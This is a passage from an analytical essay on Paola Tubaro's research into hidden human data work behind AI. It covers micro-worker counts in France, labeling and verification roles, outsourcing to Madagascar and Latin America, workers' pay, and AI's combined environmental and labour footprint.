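This is 5.6% of the 50,000 accounts Foule Factory advertised. Applying the same percentage to all 319,096 French accounts gives 17,869 people.

Some people use several platforms. In the survey 16.6% did, so the researchers reduced each total by 16.6%.

| Group | Basis of the estimate | Before the reduction | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very active | Capture-recapture on Foule Factory, extended to all seven platforms | 17,869 | 14,903 |
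| Routine | Monthly visitors from France | 62,754 | 52,337 |
| Casual | Accounts, adjusted for the French share of visitors | 319,096 | 266,126 |

Respondents used 1.27 platforms on average, so dividing by 1.27 seems the more natural correction. It would lower the last figure to about 251,000, a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

The three numbers differ so much mainly because they count different things: people likely to take a given task, people who visit in a given month, and accounts. The capture-recapture result is also very sensitive to its assumptions. Eager workers are more likely to appear in both rounds, which makes the estimate too low. When the researchers adjusted for this using the number of tasks respondents had done, their estimate for Foule Factory rose to 6,531, close to the platform's 6,958 monthly French visitors. With values from a study of Mechanical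 Turk, it rose to 34,166, twelve times the original figure.

In February *Le Monde* reported in a headline that France had more than 250,000 micro-workers. Barraud de Lagerie, Gros and Sigalo Santos, three sociologists who had also surveyed Foule Factory, replied in *Emportés par la foule* (2019) that the number was at least ten times too high, because most of the accounts counted belonged to people who no longer used them. They published it as a working paper of CREST, the research center that Tubaro would join in 2022.

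They had posted a five-minute questionnaire paying €1.50, often the only task available. It drew 559 responses in a week but took 64 days to reach 1,006. They concluded that Foule Factory had between 1,000 and 3,000 workers. Nearly half of their respondents worked at most a few minutes a month, and two-thirds earned less than €5.

They also pointed out that capture-recapture estimates a whole population, not just its most active members. DiPLab had told people to answer only once, which would reduce repeat responses and make the estimate too high. They provisionally accepted 15,000 as the number of people who visited a micro-work platform at least occasionally.

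The critics were right about the headline, because an account is weak evidence of work. Le Ludec and his co-authors encouraged readers to confuse the two by calling the largest group "casual" micro-workers and comparing the micro-workforce with France's roughly 14,000 Uber drivers, although most Uber drivers in Paris worked more than ten hours a week. It is less clear that 15,000 is the right total, because the repeated instruction and the eager respondents distort the estimate in opposite directions.

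Tubaro, Le Ludec and Casilli revised the paper for a journal as *Counting 'micro-workers'* (2020). They did not cite the critique, but they now called the 260,000 "registered" and described the 15,000 as speculation. They also said that the three figures could not be added together or treated as nested groups. But *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a later DiPLab study, again refers to about 260,000 "workers".

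The 2020 article makes a better case for why registrations matter. A platform can use a large number of accounts to attract clients, and can call on idle members when a big order arrives. With so many people available for so few tasks, pay stays low. Barraud de Lagerie and her co-authors similarly feared that workers who believe they have tens of thousands of competitors will be in a weaker position. If so, repeating the platforms' large numbers without saying what they count helps the platforms.

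### The trainer, the verifier and the imitator

In *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) examined what this work is for. They used the French interviews and survey, along with the platforms' advertising, to identify three roles.

The trainer prepares data. Much machine learning is supervised, meaning that an algorithm learns from examples that people have labeled. One task on Foule Factory was to mark the vegetables in photographs of salads. An unemployed 25-year-old who did it had no idea why anyone would want it: "I think everyone knows what a tomato is, I hope." A teacher who did the same task guessed that it was for a nutrition app.

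The verifier checks what a finished system produces. One interviewee, J., spent six months listening to recordings, most of them 3 to 15 seconds long, of people talking to a virtual assistant. She compared each recording with the assistant's transcription, corrected mistakes and tagged noises that might have caused them. The users had not been told that she was listening.

The imitator does work that customers believe a machine is doing. A student who interned at a start-up selling luxury travel recommendations said that workers in Madagascar did everything, though software was supposed to choose the recommendations from customers' social media. The founder of a Paris start-up accused his competitors of similar deception and claimed that "Madagascar is the leader in French artificial intelligence". Such accounts show that the practice exists, but not how common it is. Tubaro and her co-authors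 also cite a 2019 review by the investment firm MMC Ventures, which found evidence of AI in only about 60% of some 2,800 European "AI start-ups". The other 40% did not necessarily have people secretly doing the work.

The three researchers argued that AI would continue to need this labor even as the technology improved, because changing conditions require new data and better software creates demand for more precise labels. One example is the car industry, which Tubaro and Casilli had written about in 2019. A self-driving car must recognize a dog crossing the street, and clients who once wanted a rectangle around each object increasingly wanted every pixel assigned to the correct object. Software could do part of this work, but people still had to handle the details.

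Verification strengthens the argument because even an algorithm that learns without labels can make mistakes that somebody has to find. Imitation continues as long as people cost less than machines, and a start-up that can't afford powerful computers and specialized engineers may find it easier to pay people a few cents per task.

This argument is convincing that some human work will remain, but much less convincing about how much. A company that trusts its system more can check one result in a thousand instead of one in ten. The researchers did make their forecast conditional on AI continuing to rely on statistical learning from data and on investors continuing to fund it. They also did not expect the work always to take the form of micro-tasks on platforms. Labeling every pixel in an image takes more time and skill than drawing a rectangle around an object, and some firms were already hiring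 employees for such work, mostly in emerging countries.

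## CREST and the worldwide study of data work, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, Tubaro and Casilli began studying data work abroad because many French technology companies turned out to be buying it in poorer French-speaking countries. The French national research agency funded their main project, HUSH ("The human supply chain behind smart technologies"), from 2020 to 2023. Casilli was its principal investigator, according to *Introduction. Digital labor and crisis of the wage labor system* (Chicchi, Marrone and Casilli, 2022). CNRS and the Maison des Sciences de l'Homme funded a companion project, TRIA, from 2020 to 2022.

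Tubaro and Casilli seem to have divided the fieldwork. Casilli's institution, now called Télécom Paris, approved the data collection in Madagascar and Egypt, and CNRS approved it in Spain and Latin America. Casilli wrote a 2023 article on Madagascar with Clément Le Ludec and Maxime Cornet, a researcher at Télécom Paris. Tubaro worked on the Spanish-speaking countries with Juana Torres Cierpe, a labor sociologist at Inria. Matheus Viana Braz, a Brazilian psychologist, extended the research to Brazil.

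On 1 September 2022 Tubaro moved to CREST, an economics and statistics center in Palaiseau, south of Paris. The move brought her back among economists almost eighteen years after her thesis. CREST belongs jointly to CNRS, the statistics school ENSAE and the Institut Polytechnique de Paris.

Tubaro was probably already a research director before the move, because an undated profile in the journal *Internet Policy Review* gives her that title at LISN, her previous laboratory. Neither the profile nor her own page gives the date CNRS promoted her. The European Academy of Sociology elected her a fellow in October 2021. In 2023 she held a fellowship at Churchill College, Cambridge, and she is still a visiting fellow at the university's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, where Casilli is an affiliate.

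### Offices in Antananarivo, bedrooms in Caracas

In *Where does AI come from?* (2025), Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues tried to explain why data work takes very different forms from one country to another. They mainly compared France, Madagascar and Venezuela, but also looked at Egypt, Spain and the rest of Spanish-speaking Latin America. They added 294 questionnaires from Madagascar and 2,428 from Spain and Latin America to the 908 from France. They also interviewed 215 people in Madagascar, including 180 workers, observed four data companies in the capital, Antananarivo, and spoke to the managers of three more in Cairo.

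A company that needs labeled data can post the tasks on an online marketplace, where strangers do them. Sociologists call this an "arm's length" tie. The company can also hire a supplier with an office, managers and staff, and work with it for months or years. This is an "embedded" tie, in which the two sides know each other and have some trust in each other.

Tubaro and her co-authors argue that the choice between an open marketplace and a known supplier depends largely on the task. Someone who wants 10,000 people to record a sentence needs volume and variety, and a marketplace provides both. Checking a product's output may mean showing workers confidential data, which is a reason to prefer a known supplier. Another reason is secrecy, when people are doing work that the software is supposed to do. In some French shops, for example, workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo watched the footage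 from "smart" cameras and alerted security guards to shoplifters, a task the cameras were supposed to perform themselves.

Some arrangements fall in between. One French worker checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users. The American client used a Chinese platform, which advertised the job on a Japanese website, recruited through a Spanish subcontractor and left daily management to a contractor in Italy. The researchers call such chains "deep labour", a play on "deep learning", the many-layered kind of machine learning behind modern AI.

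Local conditions also affect where people do data work. Home internet is very expensive in Madagascar, and the country has sold call-center services to foreign companies since the 1990s, so data work moved into existing offices. Venezuela had almost no such industry. When its currency collapsed, people signed up from home for international platforms that paid in dollars. One platform then limited Venezuelans to 10% of the tasks in each international project, partly because it considered their work poor. The researchers blame the quality problems on power cuts, slow connections and old computers.

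The effect of the task is hard to separate from the effect of the place, since Madagascar has both the sensitive tasks and the conditions that favor offices. The French evidence helps more because it compares tasks within one country. Simple preparation tasks there mostly went through marketplaces, while checking went through combinations of firms and platforms.

The study also shows that employee status under labor law is not enough to secure good conditions for data workers. Most arguments about platform work are about whether the workers should count as employees. In Madagascar, formal data companies already employ theirs, yet contracts are often short, pay arrives late and wages lag behind inflation. Tubaro and her colleagues attribute these problems to outsourcing, which cuts workers off from the wealth of the AI companies. Outsourcing is probably part of the cause, but Malagasy data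 workers earn about as much as others in the local outsourcing sector, so local wages must explain a good deal too.

### Who the workers are and what they earn

Two further studies describe the workers on marketplace platforms. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) compares Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela. Tubaro and Casilli wrote it with Torres Cierpe, Viana Braz and the Argentine researchers Mariana Fernández Massi and Julieta Longo. *Data Work in Egypt* (2025), a DiPLab report for 2025–2026, draws on a survey of Egyptians and ten small focus groups. Myriam Raymond of the University of Angers wrote it with Casilli, Tubaro and Lucy Neveux, a student at ENSAE and the business school HEC.

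Both teams posted long questionnaires as paid tasks on the platform Microworkers. They also used a second platform, Clickworker, everywhere except Brazil.

| | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey period | 2021–22 | 2023 | 2021–22 | 2024 |
| Questionnaires | 220 | 477 | 214 | 639 complete, 308 partial |
| Women | 30% | 64% | 36% | 24% |
| University degree | 41% | 43% | 63% | at least 70% |
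| Average monthly earnings from data work | $83 | $112 | $70 | $59 |
| Data work is the main income | 31% | 34% | 75% | no comparable figure |

Argentines mostly did data work on the side, and more than half put the money into savings. The work was attractive because it paid in dollars. In 2022 the unofficial exchange rate averaged 98% above the official one, so a dollar exchanged informally bought almost twice as many pesos. Getting that rate took some financial skill in using virtual wallets, cryptocurrencies and black-market dealers, and the people who managed it were mostly young, educated men.

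In Brazil the typical worker was a woman, often with children and without a proper job. Respondents' household income averaged $359 a month, compared with $524 in the general population. They spent about 15.5 hours a week on platforms and earned roughly $1.70 an hour. Women earned slightly more than men, partly because they logged in more often, for short periods between other duties.

Venezuelans were the best educated of the three groups and depended most on the work. Many had degrees in engineering or computing and were solving captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, for $0.50 to $1.50 per thousand. Tubaro and her colleagues call this a "virtual brain drain". They also say that pay for even the smallest tasks compares well with local wages, but the average Venezuelan wage they quote is $138 a month, nearly twice what respondents earned from data work. Data work may still have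 been the best choice for many respondents, because dollars hold their value better than bolívars and public employees earned less than the average wage.

The Egyptian report emphasizes that workers earn less than half the minimum wage of $147 a month. Its respondents' monthly income was low in large part because they spent only 12.3 hours a week on platforms, and irregular work was one of their main complaints. They earned $1.22 an hour, slightly more than the $1.01 the report gives as the national average.

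The report also compares the $1.22 with $4.43, which it gives as the average for developing countries in a 2018 survey by the International Labour Organization (ILO). The Latin American study cites $1.33 for Africa from the same survey, a much closer comparison that suggests pay has stagnated rather than collapsed.

Egyptians also had trouble getting their money. One focus group participant said that Clickworker held each payment for 39 days before sending it to PayPal, and that the transfer to a bank card then had to wait until the start of the next month. In the survey, 120 people said they had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates.

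None of these samples is representative, because nobody knows how many people do data work or who they are. Still, the workers sampled were highly educated in every country studied, which counts against an early hope that micro-work would mainly help people with few skills.

### Personal networks again

Venezuelans compete fiercely with one another, yet they also help one another more than any other nationality in the Latin American surveys. An 18-year-old who had founded an online group for Microworkers users told the *Global Inequalities* researchers that he wanted to give and receive help.

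In *Uninvited Protagonists*, Torres Cierpe and Tubaro (2025) studied this cooperation using the concept of the personal network, which Tubaro had used in the ANAMIA survey of people with eating disorders. They combined survey data and interviews to learn whom workers turned to and what they could do as a result. Family and neighbors are strong local ties, contacts in online groups are weak ties, and some relationships mix the two.

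They distinguished three kinds of action. Resilience means getting by, reworking means improving one's position within the existing rules, and resistance means challenging those rules. They found all three, but less resistance than resilience or reworking. In the wider research, workers shared, for example, keyboard shortcuts, scripts that got around the 10% quota, and virtual private networks that made them appear to be in another country.

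The article moves away from the common picture of the isolated platform worker, which fits France better than Venezuela. As in the ANAMIA findings, people got different kinds of help from online acquaintances than from those close to them. But mutual help does not easily become collective bargaining. A participant in the Egyptian focus groups recalled that workers were banned after complaining together about a pay cut.

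Tubaro has also continued other network research. Institut Polytechnique de Paris lists a 2024 article on how AI spread through neuroscience, and one on alliances in water infrastructure that she wrote with Yasaman Sarabi, who was also her co-author on online privacy.

### The dual footprint

Tubaro's solo paper *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) examines AI's environmental impact together with its labor. Researchers usually study the two separately.

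In environmental accounting, a footprint adds up everything a product uses, including resources from other countries. A carbon footprint is a weight of carbon dioxide, and a material footprint is a weight of raw materials. Researchers have also calculated a country's "bad labor" footprint, which counts problems such as child labor and insecure jobs behind its imports. Tubaro could not calculate one for AI because official statistics have no clear category for data work. Her dual footprint is more like a map of which places supply AI's minerals and data work, and who in those places bears the burden.

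Tubaro looked at Argentina and Madagascar, which both export minerals and data work. Argentina sells lithium and data work to the United States. Madagascar sells data work to France, and nickel and cobalt to Japan and South Korea. The metals come from Ambatovy, a huge mine in which Japanese and South Korean companies have invested. In 2021 mining made up 32% of Madagascar's exports but brought in only about 1% of government revenue.

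Tubaro's main argument about labor is that local employers and families subsidize AI companies abroad. An Argentine can accept a platform job without benefits because another employer provides them. Many young data workers in Antananarivo live with their parents because they can't afford to move out. She concludes that the industry "fails to ensure the conditions of its own production".

This is a good account of why such low pay can continue, but it doesn't show that the arrangement must end, since parents can house their adult children for a very long time. The evidence supports the charge that the arrangement is unfair more strongly than that it is unsustainable.

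A bigger problem on the mineral side is that Tubaro does not estimate how much of the lithium, nickel or cobalt goes into AI. Most lithium goes into electric vehicle batteries. She cites a calculation that running one generative AI service for a year takes as much metal and mineral as making 5,659 smartphones, but manufacturers sell more than a billion smartphones a year. Many AI services exist, and data centers have grown quickly, but without a total it is impossible to say how much AI contributes to the conflicts around a mine.

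Studying the two subjects together still seems worthwhile. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a review of 1,291 studies, concludes that researchers have largely overlooked the social effects of AI's supply chain.

### Her views on regulation and risk

Drawing on this research, Tubaro proposes that AI ethics cover how companies produce a system as well as what the system does to its users. She teaches two short ethics courses to data science students at ENSAE.

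Tubaro and her co-authors support due diligence laws, which make a company responsible for labor and human rights throughout its supply chain, including abroad. France and Germany have such laws. They suit data work better than a rule about employee status because they can cover both a platform and an office in Antananarivo. But the laws were written for large multinationals, and many of the French buyers are start-ups. Tubaro and her colleagues acknowledge that the laws would need to be adapted.

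She also proposes that researchers who develop or use AI disclose the data work behind it, including how many people did the work, where they lived, what instructions they received and how much they earned. A description would be enough if exact figures were unavailable. A team that hired its own annotators could easily provide this information, but a biologist using a commercial chatbot has no way of knowing it, so the rule would achieve little unless AI companies disclosed it first.

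The Egyptian report also calls on platforms to pay at least the minimum wage, limit clients' freedom to reject finished work, explain how they allocate tasks and offer mediation in disputes. In 2024 Tubaro co-wrote a report on European AI's data workers for the Left group in the European Parliament.

Her press interviews cover related subjects. CREST's *Latest News* mentions "A dollar for your face", a February 2023 interview with AlgorithmWatch about the market for personal data, and a January 2024 interview with *Le Monde* about how AI affects women and men at work. She is not opposed to AI as such, and has taken part in AI4TRUST, a project that uses it against disinformation.

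Tubaro writes about low pay, insecurity, environmental damage and growing inequality between countries, all of which are already happening. She has made no known statement on loss of control over AI or on catastrophic risk. Her 2025 articles discuss neither, though a 2026 interview might. The articles are about labor, so the omission is weak evidence of what she thinks about other dangers.

### Will AI keep needing these workers?

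In the dual footprint article, Tubaro writes that AI's demands for minerals and for data work both "give no sign of diminishing", but there are now some signs that demand for data work is diminishing.

Rest of World, a news outlet that covers technology outside the West, reports that data jobs have become scarce and poorly paid for Venezuelans since the rise of generative AI. In 2018, Venezuelans made up as much as 75% of the workforce at some AI-training companies. Workers told the outlet that they had to find ways to compete with AI or quit.

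Several changes could produce this result. A model can label images or text itself and leave only doubtful cases to people. It can also write "synthetic" training examples. For some skills, developers can do without labels. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason without human-written solutions, by trial and error on problems whose answers a program could check.

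DeepSeek's next step, however, supports Tubaro's argument. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, so the company had human annotators clean up examples for R1, the version intended for users. This is close to what Tubaro and her colleagues have argued since 2020, that automation moves human work to another stage. In 2025 she gave the example of "red teaming", in which people try to make a model produce harmful output so that its developers can fix it.

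But the new work often goes to different people. Developers increasingly want programmers, doctors and lawyers to write and judge answers. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI laid off about 500 general annotators while planning to hire many more specialists. *Where does AI come from?* acknowledged that some tasks were becoming longer and more complex but said their added value remained limited, which no longer seems right. Some of the engineers in Caracas and Cairo could probably do expert work, but platforms may not offer it to them, since clients often choose workers by country.

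Tubaro's evidence for growing demand is mainly a market forecast that spending on data collection and labeling will rise from $3.77 billion in 2024 to $17.10 billion in 2030. Spending is a poor guide to the number of workers. If a company replaces 10 million hours of labeling at $3 an hour with 1 million hours of expert work at $50, its spending rises from $30 million to $50 million while the hours worked fall by 90%. She also cites ILO evidence that a rising share of data work comes from poorer countries, but it dates from 2021, before ChatGPT.

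More than 600 people on two platforms completed the Egyptian survey in mid-2024, and most had used their platforms for less than seven months. Generative AI had evidently not closed this market to newcomers. But a questionnaire posted as a task reaches only people still looking for tasks, so it would miss people like the Venezuelans who gave up.

Platforms can also change their terms quickly. In *How do platforms pay data workers?*, Posada, Quijano and Tubaro studied Remotasks Plus Venezuela, a program that promised Venezuelans training and a minimum hourly wage. Remotasks, a subsidiary of the AI data company Scale AI, ran it from March 2020 to April 2021.

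Following the same workers over several years would give a better answer. DiPLab has done this once, when it sent a second questionnaire to its Latin American respondents on Microworkers in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November. Many had already left, though fewer in Argentina and Venezuela than elsewhere.
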